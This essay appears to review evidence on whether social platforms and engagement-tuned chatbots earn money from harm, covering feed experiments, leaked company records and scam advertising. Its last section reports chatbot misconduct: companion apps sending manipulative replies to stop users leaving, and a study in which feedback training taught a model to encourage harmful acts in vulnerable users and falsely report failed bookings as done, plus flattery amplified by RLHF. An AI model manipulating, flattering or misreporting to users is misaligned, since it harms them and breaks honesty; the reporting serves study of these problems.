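Social comparison lacks similar experimental support as a cause of engagement. Researchers have proposed it to explain why social media makes some people unhappy, which would make it a result of use. None of the experiments described here removed flattering or idealised posts and measured whether people then used the platform less. People who compare themselves with others might stay longer because of it, or leave to avoid it.

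The experiments on feeds also did not test emotional dependence or fraud. Researchers have studied emotional dependence mainly with chatbots. Engagement is the wrong measure for fraud because scam advertisers pay the platform directly.

### Does turning off the algorithm make people less polarised?

Experiments have also tested whether engagement-based feeds cause harm, and some of the largest found no detectable effect. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta changed some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds. Stray and colleagues summarise four changes: a chronological feed, fewer reshared posts, less content from like-minded sources, and no political ads. None had a detectable effect on polarisation or the other political attitudes the researchers measured.

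According to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, the chronological feed study showed that the algorithm increased both engagement and exposure to uncivil content. This fits the idea that incivility holds attention, but the algorithm changes many things at once, so the extra engagement could equally come from more interesting posts. The null result on attitudes is more informative. People used a different feed for up to three months, and their feelings about the other party did not measurably change.

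This does not prove that the algorithms are harmless, for two main reasons. Changing a few people's feeds does not change what politicians and creators post for everyone else, and the algorithm may do much of its harm by rewarding what they post. Switching an algorithm off for a few months also may not reverse the effects it has already had.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues found evidence for such a lasting effect in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. According to the paper's figures, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made users' policy priorities more conservative by 0.12. Switching it off did not change their views or, according to Nature Asia, which accounts they followed.

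The difference probably arises because the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, many of them run by conservative activists, and those accounts stayed in people's feeds after the algorithm was switched off. A study that only switches an algorithm off could therefore find no effect even if the algorithm had already changed people's views.

But becoming more conservative is not in itself a harm, and hostility between the parties did not change in either direction. On that measure, the results on X match those on Facebook and Instagram. Experiments that changed the amount of hostile or constructive content did shift people's feelings, but only by a degree or two. What a feed contains seems to matter more than whether its order is algorithmic or chronological.

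Experiments outside the large platforms can control the ranking more tightly. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports that a personalised ranking that rewarded engagement increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content, compared with a neutral ranking. This shows that such a feedback loop can occur with real people. The size of the effect on a commercial feed, which uses many other signals, is still unknown.

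### Do people feel better when they quit?

In other experiments, researchers pay people to stop using a platform. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues cite two by Allcott and co-authors. Leaving Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Leaving it before the 2020 election improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.06 standard deviations.

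These effects are small. If well-being follows a bell curve, an improvement of 0.09 would move someone from the 50th percentile to just below the 54th, and one of 0.06 would move them to about the 52nd. But an average gain of 0.06 could mean that everyone feels very slightly better, or that a tenth of people gain 0.6 and the rest gain nothing.

Participants also know whether they have quit, and there is no placebo for quitting. Many have heard that social media is bad for them, so they may expect to feel better and answer the questionnaire accordingly. Those who expect to feel cut off could bias the result the other way. With effects this small, expectations could account for much of the result.

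Extensions that change a feed without announcing it largely avoid this problem. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and most of the others guessed wrongly what had changed. But such experiments can't replace the studies of quitting, because hiding a few posts is a different treatment from leaving a platform.

Another approach avoids both payments and expectations by using Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges from 2004 to 2006. Braghieri and co-authors found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. This design also measures the effect of a whole community joining, which matters if people feel left out when they quit alone. Its weakness is that Facebook in 2006 was much simpler than any large platform today.

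Together with the results on hiding toxic posts, these studies suggest that hostile content may not be what makes Facebook slightly bad for people on average. People felt somewhat better when they stopped using Facebook, but in one experiment they felt worse without its toxic posts. Social comparison or lost sleep could explain the difference. Meta also ran its own deactivation study.

None of these designs can show whether unhappiness produces engagement, because the researchers reduce people's use and then measure the effect on their feelings.

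### The dispute over teenagers

The dispute is sharpest over teenagers, for whom the experimental evidence is weakest. The large feed experiments described here recruited adults, and their results may not apply to 13-year-olds.

Researchers who see a serious danger point to the harm found when Facebook arrived at colleges, and to the ways a platform can affect a whole group. If teenagers are in the kind of trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among college students, studies of individuals who quit alone would understate the harm. Some of the concern has broad support. Capraro, Globig and colleagues brought together a large group of researchers, including Braghieri, for *A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media*, though they describe the impacts in the title as "potential".

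Sceptics reply that much of the evidence is correlational and that unhappy teenagers may spend more time online. Suppose that 20 out of 100 teenagers are depressed, and that social media affects nobody's mood. Half of the depressed teenagers use it heavily, compared with a quarter of the others. There are 30 heavy users, of whom 10 are depressed, and 70 lighter users, of whom 10 are depressed. The depression rate is therefore 33% among heavy users and 14% among lighter users, even though social media caused none of the depression.

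Comparisons between countries add to the doubt. MediaSmarts' *How Can Media Use Affect Wellbeing?* notes that Finland often ranks first in national happiness even though nearly all its teenagers use social media. Around the world, people with internet access also tend to report more satisfaction with their lives. But national rankings cover people of all ages, and Finland differs from other countries in many ways, including how well its schools and libraries teach people to judge what they see online. People with internet access also tend to have higher incomes. These comparisons show that a country can be happy when most of its teenagers use social media, but they don't rule out harm to those teenagers.

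A trial that randomly assigned whole schools to give up social media could test for the group effects that studies of individuals miss. Students would still know they had given it up, so the researchers would need measures that depend less on expectations, such as device-recorded sleep or doctor visits.

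## What do the companies' own records show?

The best evidence on whether a harm earns money is probably inside the companies. A platform can change the feeds of millions of people and measure the effect on its revenue, while outside researchers can hide toxic posts from a few hundred volunteers. Some of the companies' evidence has become public since 2020 through employee leaks, lawsuits and, in one case, a state government's faulty redactions.

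Internal records are good evidence of what a firm's staff measured, what they warned about and which changes the firm launched. They are weaker evidence of why it made those changes, since a memo may give only one employee's account of a meeting. Also, the public has usually seen only the passages that a journalist or lawyer chose to quote.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on the site but get more out of it. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described what followed in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* story that drew on internal documents from a large collection the former employee Frances Haugen gave the newspaper.

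According to those documents, Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. The new system gave a post 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. It then multiplied the points according to how closely the people involved were connected. Without the multipliers, a post with 100 likes earned 100 points, while one with 10 likes and four long, angry comments earned 130.

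In tests that August, time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. According to one memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful. But many users said in Facebook's surveys that their feeds had got worse, and data scientists warned that misinformation, toxicity and violence were unusually common among reshared posts.

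Publishers and politicians adapted much as the economic models of creators predict. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that it had increased the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80% because of the change to the algorithm. The head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. Both had an interest in blaming the algorithm, though Facebook's researchers took the complaints seriously.

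The staff responsible for content quality proposed to fix the problem by removing the algorithm's boost for posts that it predicted people would comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. In spring 2020, Facebook removed this boost for civic and health topics, after early tests suggested that doing so reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to remove it more widely. She told colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the company's count of meaningful social interactions.

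By then Facebook knew about the harm, so its response is some evidence of its motives. But Zuckerberg's condition was about the number of interactions, not revenue, and Hagey and Horwitz don't report how much either would have fallen. The condition was also hard to meet because the number included angry comments, so a fix that calmed arguments would lower it even if people used Facebook just as much.

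Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, replied that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent and that the company has a team to limit the damage. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

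### When removing a harm cost nothing

From 2017, Facebook's formula counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes, according to documents described in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a *Washington Post* story. Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Staff proposed reducing the angry reaction's weight that year, but managers decided not to treat some emotions differently from others. Facebook set the weight to zero in September 2020.

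Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. By the removal test, the extra harm from this weight was a side effect. The unchanged activity is less surprising given how rarely people used the angry reaction. A 2020 document counted 429 million angry reactions a week, against 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. Even at the weight Facebook adopted in 2018, when each counted as four likes, angry reactions supplied under 2% of the combined points from likes, "love" reactions and angry reactions.

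The delay looks more like caution or neglect than greed, since Facebook turned out to have nothing to lose. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the *Post*'s headline because Facebook had weighted all five new reactions equally rather than singling out anger.

The leaked documents also include a test from February 2018, in which a researcher almost completely turned off the ranking of the News Feed. According to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), users had a worse experience and Facebook made more money. This counts against the view that the ranking algorithm exists to extract revenue at users' expense, since Facebook kept the algorithm. But it also suggests that a worse product can earn more, at least for a while. People might, for example, scroll past more ads while looking for something they want to read.

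### The "bad for the world" test

The closest thing to a removal test in the leaked records dates from 2020. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, reported it in the *New York Times* after reviewing a summary that staff had posted on Facebook's internal network:

1. Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to get the answer "bad".
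2. A team trained an algorithm to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts down the feed.
3. People saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. The team wrote that "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions".
4. The team tried again, demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall.
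5. Facebook approved the second version.

On the simplest reading, Facebook removed the bad content that was only a side effect and kept the bad content that brought people back to the site. But the second version changed both how strongly Facebook demoted posts and which posts it demoted, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of either change alone. Users might also call an accurate report of a massacre bad for the world and still want to read it. The story doesn't give the size of the fall in sessions, which could have been tiny.

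Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never makes a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent. He added that the people who had talked to the *Times* had no authority over such decisions. Neither point contradicts the team's summary, in which the team gave the fall in sessions as its reason for trying something else.

Outside experiments offer little evidence on social comparison, but a test of hidden like counts is relevant to it. The discussion paper *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) describes a prototype that could hide a post's like count from everyone but the person who posted it. It reports that in tests on Facebook and Instagram, likes mattered less to teenagers and their well-being improved, while measures of revenue, advertising and engagement fell. This fits the idea that comparing likes keeps people on the app. But hiding the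 counts also made popular posts harder to find, so some of the fall could come from losing a useful feature.

### Project Mercury

Meta's deactivation study, code-named Project Mercury, became public through a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. The districts' lawyers described it in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief arguing that the case should go to trial. Insurance Journal carried the Reuters report as *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). At the time, the underlying documents were not public, and Meta had asked the court to strike them. Stone said Meta objected only to the breadth of what the plaintiffs wanted to unseal.

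In 2020, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effect of leaving Facebook. According to internal documents quoted in the brief, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The brief alleges that Meta then stopped further work and declared the findings tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One staff researcher disagreed and wrote, "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison".

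Another employee brought up tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful and kept quiet. LegalReader's *Meta Ended Research After Participants Reported Less Depression, Anxiety Without Facebook* (2025) quotes the remark at greater length. The employee was asking how it would look if the results were bad, Meta did not publish them and they leaked, and may have written this before anyone knew the results. The remark shows that staff worried about a cover-up, but not that one took place.

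Stone replied that Mercury was a pilot for a study Meta had designed to separate the effect of quitting Facebook from the effect of people's expectations. He said Meta stopped because the pilot showed that the design had failed. He said the result showed only that "people who believed using Facebook was bad for them" felt better without it.

This is a serious objection, because academic studies of quitting have the same weakness. But it doesn't show that the effect was imaginary. People who think Facebook is bad for them may think so because it is, in which case they would gain the most from stopping. A failed pilot is also a reason to try a better design, such as changing the product without telling users.

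The brief also alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Mercury's results contradict that statement only if they covered teenage girls and Meta believed them. The quoted findings refer to people who stopped using Facebook, without specifying teenage girls.

Even on the plaintiffs' account, Mercury shows only that using Facebook causes harm, not that Meta earns revenue from that harm. Another allegation in the brief comes closer to showing a link to revenue. According to the summary in The Tech Oversight Project's *Bombshell Emails Expose Meta's Laissez Faire Sex Trafficking Policy, Lies to Congress* (2025), the plaintiffs say Meta recognised that optimising for teenagers' engagement meant showing them more harmful content, and kept optimising for it anyway. They also say Meta blocked tests of safety features that it feared would hurt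 growth. Stone rejected the allegations as resting on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

### Scam advertising

In late 2025, Reuters published a series on fraudulent advertising at Meta, based on several years of internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes republished the stories after they won an award. The documents came from Meta's finance, legal, engineering and safety staff, among others, and the stories do not identify who leaked them. They include these details:

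- Late in 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion.
- Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud.
- Suspected scammers below that threshold had to pay more to win an ad auction, a policy that Meta called "penalty bids".
- In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million.
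- Users who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more of them, because the system that personalises ads treats a click as a sign of interest.

Fraud is an unusually clean example of harm as mechanism. With hostile posts or compulsive use, someone has to show that the harm increases engagement and that engagement increases revenue. A scammer pays Meta directly and recovers the cost from victims:

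victims' losses → scammer's budget → payment for ads → Meta's revenue

If nobody lost money to scams, scammers would have no reason to pay Meta for ads. Meta has told investors that its efforts against illicit advertising "adversely affect our revenue", which comes close to conceding that removing the harm would reduce its revenue.

Judging by Meta's documents, scammers appear to need few victims to cover the cost of their ads. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them, or roughly $1.28 per thousand showings. At that rate, a scammer can cover the cost of a million showings by taking $1,300 from one person.

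If these ads disappeared, Meta would lose only part of the $7 billion, because the next-highest bidder in each auction would take the scammer's place. If the scammer pays $1.28 per thousand showings and the next advertiser would pay $1, Meta loses 28 cents. At that ratio, removing all the high-risk scam ads would cost Meta about $1.5 billion a year, though the loss would grow if having fewer bidders pushed prices down. The $16 billion figure overstates the value of fraud to Meta even more, because it also includes ads for illegal casinos and banned products, whose customers may get what they paid for.

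The loss might be even smaller over a longer period. In *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025), Rob Leathern, who once ran Facebook's business integrity operations, said that scams make advertising less effective for everyone because people stop trusting it.

Meta's 95% threshold for banning advertisers protects honest businesses, but it also exposes users to many fraudulent ones. Suppose the software is 90% certain that each of 100 advertisers is a fraud, and its estimates are accurate. Ninety of them are frauds, and Meta lets all 100 keep advertising to avoid banning the ten honest ones.

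Meta uses penalty bids with this group, which both reduce fraud and earn money from it. Suppose a suspected scammer bids $20 per thousand showings, Meta counts the bid as only $10, and the winner pays just enough to win. The scammer now loses to a shop that bids $12. It still beats a shop that bids $8, but pays $16 instead of $8 because Meta counts only half its bid. Stone said that the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, Meta gave up some money overall, but less than it would have by banning these advertisers.

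The 0.15% limit capped how much revenue the firm would give up to reduce a harm it had already measured. Another document put Meta's revenue from scam ads that carried a higher legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months, and $135 million is less than 4% of that. The limit also covered honest ads that the team blocked by mistake, so the team could remove even less fraud. Stone replied that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. But the manager in charge had told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

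In 2024, about 19% of Meta's $18 billion in revenue from Chinese advertisers came from ads for scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. According to a document from late 2024, the team was then "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and a follow-up from Zuckerberg. Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary, that Zuckerberg had not ordered Meta to disband it and that he had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

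When staff later found that 800 Chinese accounts had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind them. A colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said the figures in that document were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

Meta's main reply to the series was that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. Stone said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. He also said Meta had made the estimate to plan its spending against fraud, that it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The documents partly support him, since they show that Meta planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods to 7.3%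 by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

The fall in reports could mean that users are seeing fewer scams or that they have given up reporting them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters who sent messages to users. The number of ads removed is also hard to interpret. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* notes that Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, but a firm can remove more ads because it enforces its rules better or because it attracts more scams. Platformer points out that no platform publishes the figures needed for a proper comparison.

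### TikTok's habit moment and its time limit

In October 2024, Kentucky's attorney general sued TikTok and blacked out parts of the complaint that quoted internal documents, but a reporter could still read the hidden text by copying and pasting it. Kentucky Public Radio published excerpts before a judge sealed the complaint. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) then described the rest in *States probed TikTok for years*, for NPR, the American public radio network.

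The Associated Press' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that a user reaches what TikTok called the "habit moment" by watching 260 videos in the first week. According to the complaint, some videos last only eight seconds, so this could take under 35 minutes, after which a user "is likely to become addicted".

The addiction claim is the state's interpretation. At an average of 30 seconds per video, 260 videos would take over two hours, or about 19 minutes a day for a week. People who watch that many may also come back because they like the app. Still, the figure shows that TikTok studied how habits form, and according to the complaint, staff presented it in work on keeping users.

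The records on TikTok's time-limit tool are stronger evidence because they include a test. After 60 minutes of use in a day, the tool shows teenagers a prompt that they can dismiss. In the test, it cut their average use from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, or 1.4%. TikTok launched and publicised it anyway. A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent," and reducing screen time was not among TikTok's measures of success for the tool. The first measure was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage".

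According to the complaint, TikTok planned to revisit the design if the tool cut use by more than 10%, and an executive approved it only on condition that it barely affected the company's core metrics. These conditions in effect protected time spent by limiting how well a safety feature could work. But the state also says in the complaint, quoted by Louisville Public Media (2024), that use fell far less than TikTok had expected and approved as acceptable. TikTok was apparently willing to lose some viewing time, but did not try again when the tool reduced it very little.

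In a 2021 strategy document, TikTok staff wrote that "compulsive usage on TikTok is rampant and our users need better tools". They also wrote that the biggest deterrent to using TikTok was users' belief that it was addictive. The document appears in The Tech Oversight Project's list of court exhibits, *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026). If the staff were right, TikTok's reputation for being addictive was discouraging people from using it, so the firm had a commercial reason to reduce compulsive use, or at least to appear to.

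TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. He pointed to safeguards the company had introduced voluntarily, including default screen-time limits.

### Testimony in the 2026 trials

In a Los Angeles trial in early 2026, a young woman known as KGM claimed that social media had harmed her. TikTok and Snap settled, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked Zuckerberg about his statement to Congress that Instagram's staff did not have goals for increasing the time people spent on the app. According to Education Week (2026), Lanier then presented internal documents that seemed to contradict his statement. Such goals would show that Instagram wanted people to stay longer, but not that it sought to harm them.

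YouTube's lawyer argued that KGM herself was not addicted to YouTube. He cited her sworn statement that she was not, and said that about 10,000 pages of her medical records contained no example of such an addiction (Fortune, 2026). A document about average users cannot refute this argument, because a product can harm many people without harming a particular person.

In August 2026, a group of states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California. Arturo Béjar, who worked on safety at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant on Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021, testified that safety was "not a meaningful priority". According to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026), he said the company almost always chose usage and revenue over safety. He called some of its safety features "designed to fail" because users have to switch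 them on, and compared them to an air bag that drivers must activate on every trip.

Béjar also described the incentive, saying that if users step away from the product, "they are not going to make any money" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). That is true of any business funded by advertising, including one that harms nobody. Béjar saw first-hand how the company made decisions, so his testimony is more useful on that than on how much revenue depended on harm, which he did not claim to have measured. It also can't cover what Meta did after he left in 2021.

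Meta's lawyers argued that the company knew about the risks to teenagers, worked to reduce them and did not deceive the public. In cross-examination, they asked Béjar whether he had solved any of the problems he worked on. He said none had been solved, although his colleagues were well qualified. His answer could support Meta's case if the problems are hard, or the states' case if the company did not let its staff solve them. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun to defend its record when a settlement ended the trial, before Zuckerberg could testify.

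### Who chooses what the public sees

Leakers and plaintiffs' lawyers pick documents that support their case. In October 2025, for example, a Los Angeles judge let the plaintiffs' lawyers display internal documents in open court, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025). Advocates and journalists then choose the most striking lines from those documents.

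Politico's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms* reports one of the most widely repeated exchanges, a chat between Meta employees included in a 5,807-page filing. A senior researcher wrote that Instagram "is a drug", and a colleague replied, "LOL, I mean, all social media. We're basically pushers." The exchange may have been a sincere confession or a joke, but in either case it doesn't measure harm.

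Qualifications tend to get lost as findings are repeated. The Tech Oversight Project's 2025 page lists a 2018 survey in which 58% of American Facebook users had some level of social media addiction, but it was mild for 55% and severe for 3.1%. The group's 2026 list includes a 2018 Facebook document that linked use of the site to lower well-being. A parenthesis adds that the effect reversed when researchers followed people over time. That reversal may matter more than the original correlation, because it suggests that unhappy people were using Facebook more rather than Facebook making them unhappy.

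Leaked records are poor evidence of how often a firm puts revenue first, because leakers choose which documents to copy. Suppose one firm considers 500 safety changes and rejects 20 because they would reduce engagement, while another rejects 400 for the same reason. If a leaker at each firm copied 20 memos about rejected changes, the public could not tell the firms apart. Leaked records can still show that a firm put revenue first on a particular occasion, if the document is genuine and quoted fairly.

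The angry-reaction test deserves extra weight because it came from the same leak as the most damaging documents about Facebook, yet it showed a harm that the company could remove without losing engagement. If a collection assembled by a critic contains such a result, Facebook's files may well contain others.

Companies select the evidence too, by deciding which studies to run, stop and publish, and leaks cannot reveal the results of studies they never ran. In comments on YouTube slides from 2021, also on The Tech Oversight Project's 2026 list, someone asked how the company was measuring well-being and got the answer "we're not?". Meta has said that "the full record" would show a decade of work to protect teenagers, but the Oakland trial ended after little more than a week, before Meta had presented its full defence to the jury.

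## Do chatbots tuned for engagement work the same way?

A social network mostly chooses among posts that people have already written, while a chatbot writes each reply for one user, often with a record of what that user has told it before. If flattery or clinginess raises engagement, the chatbot can produce it immediately, whereas a social network depends on creators noticing what its ranking promotes.

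Engagement can shape a chatbot in three ways:

- Firms train their models to produce more of the replies that people rate highly. The raters may be paid workers, or users who press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.
- Firms build several versions of a model, compare them in A/B tests, and may launch the one that brings the most users back.
- Designers add features such as notifications, a memory of earlier chats, or closing questions that invite another message.

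Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ratings and retention figures both favour whatever pleases the user now. A rating takes a second to collect, but regret may take weeks to appear, and firms rarely measure it.

### Replies that delay a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three chatbot datasets, and more often in longer ones. A goodbye gives a companion app a clear moment to try to keep the user from leaving.

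To find out how apps respond when users say goodbye, the team had a language model pose as a user on six popular ones. The model exchanged four messages with the app and then sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". It did this 200 times per app, and two team members judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies | Carried ads? |
|---|---|---|
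| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

Manipulative replies averaged 37.4% across the first five apps. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others pleaded that the chatbot needed the user, pressed for an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the chatbot wrote as if the user could not leave without its permission.

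Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter. It shows that a companion app can let people leave, but its result alone doesn't explain why the others don't. Character.AI hosts characters that its users create, so a possessive character may reflect its creator's taste more than the company's plan. Advertising doesn't explain the pattern well either, because Chai carried ads and had the lowest rate of the five.

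The team then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others.

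| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Would stop using the app | Would criticise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

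All five replies kept people longer. Pleading and grabbing also made readers much more likely to say they would leave the app, so a firm using them might lose more than it gained. The promise of one more thing kept people longest and had no measurable downside. A firm that A/B tested all five, with complaints as a guardrail metric, would probably drop the pleading and keep the reply that promises one more thing.

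More enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a follow-up with 1,160 Americans, the promise made participants more curious but did not increase their enjoyment, and it worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. The team also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to go. Many were being polite, including one who told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too".

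These experiments changed only one message in the chat, so they isolate its effect unusually well. But the longest delay was about 80 seconds, among paid participants who had only just met Jessie. Nobody measured whether they would have come back the next day. The ordinary farewell in the reading experiment was also rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which could have hidden a small negative effect of the promise compared with a friendlier goodbye.

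### Manipulating only the users who reward it

A chatbot can also pick up manipulation during training, without anyone designing it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They then repeated a simple cycle:

1. The chatbot replied to simulated users, whose reactions came from another language model.
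2. The simulated users gave the conversations a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.
3. A training algorithm made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the disapproved ones less likely.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot had learned to do harmful things that earned approval. It encouraged users who hoped for support in taking drugs or stealing. When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure, the chatbot claimed that the booking had gone through.

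In these first tests, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic because many people seeking emotional support would prefer honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users reward good advice and only a small share reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. Even when that share was 2%, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else sound advice. It identified them from descriptions that implied, for example, that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It also targeted them when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

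In a simplified example, 98 of 100 users approve only of good advice, and the other two, who are vulnerable, approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone good advice gets 98 thumbs-up, while encouraging everyone gets two. A chatbot that encourages only the two vulnerable users and gives the rest good advice gets all 100, so training favours targeting vulnerable users even when they are only 2% of the total.

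Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Having a second model discard conversations that looked harmful helped more, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In the booking test, for example, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of travelling.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original because the tests contained few of the cues that set off the bad behaviour. Adding safety examples improved the scores without making the chatbot much safer. A firm therefore needs ways to detect harm to a small group, since an average would hide it.

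The experiment had no real users. Its models were small by today's standards, although the same behaviour appeared in a model with 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others that did involve people. In it, training on human ratings made a model better at convincing evaluators that its wrong answers were right.

A chatbot that manipulates people for approval does not necessarily earn its owner money. If it lies about booking a flight, the user who arrives at the airport without a ticket will probably cancel their subscription, so the lie is ordinary misalignment. Encouraging a lonely user's worst ideas could make the owner money if the user keeps coming back for the encouragement.

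### Why training on approval can increase flattery

Agreeing with the user is a milder way to win approval. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on people's preferences makes it more common. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it has two stages. People first compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score, r. Training then shifts the chatbot towards high-scoring replies without letting it drift too far from the original. In an idealised version:

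new chance of a reply = old chance × e^(βr) / Z

Here β sets how strongly training favors replies with a higher r, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the original chatbot's replies. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Now let A be 1 if a reply agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the belief. The theorem states that:

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

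If agreeing replies have a larger e^(βr) on average than correcting ones, the covariance is positive and training makes the chatbot more sycophantic. If the covariance is negative, training makes it less sycophantic.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement at 1 and correction at 0.5. With a β of 1, training raises agreement to 29%, and with a β of 4, to 65%. If the scores were swapped, a β of 4 would cut agreement to 3%. A chatbot that never agreed with the belief would not start to, because this kind of training only changes how often the chatbot gives replies it could already give.

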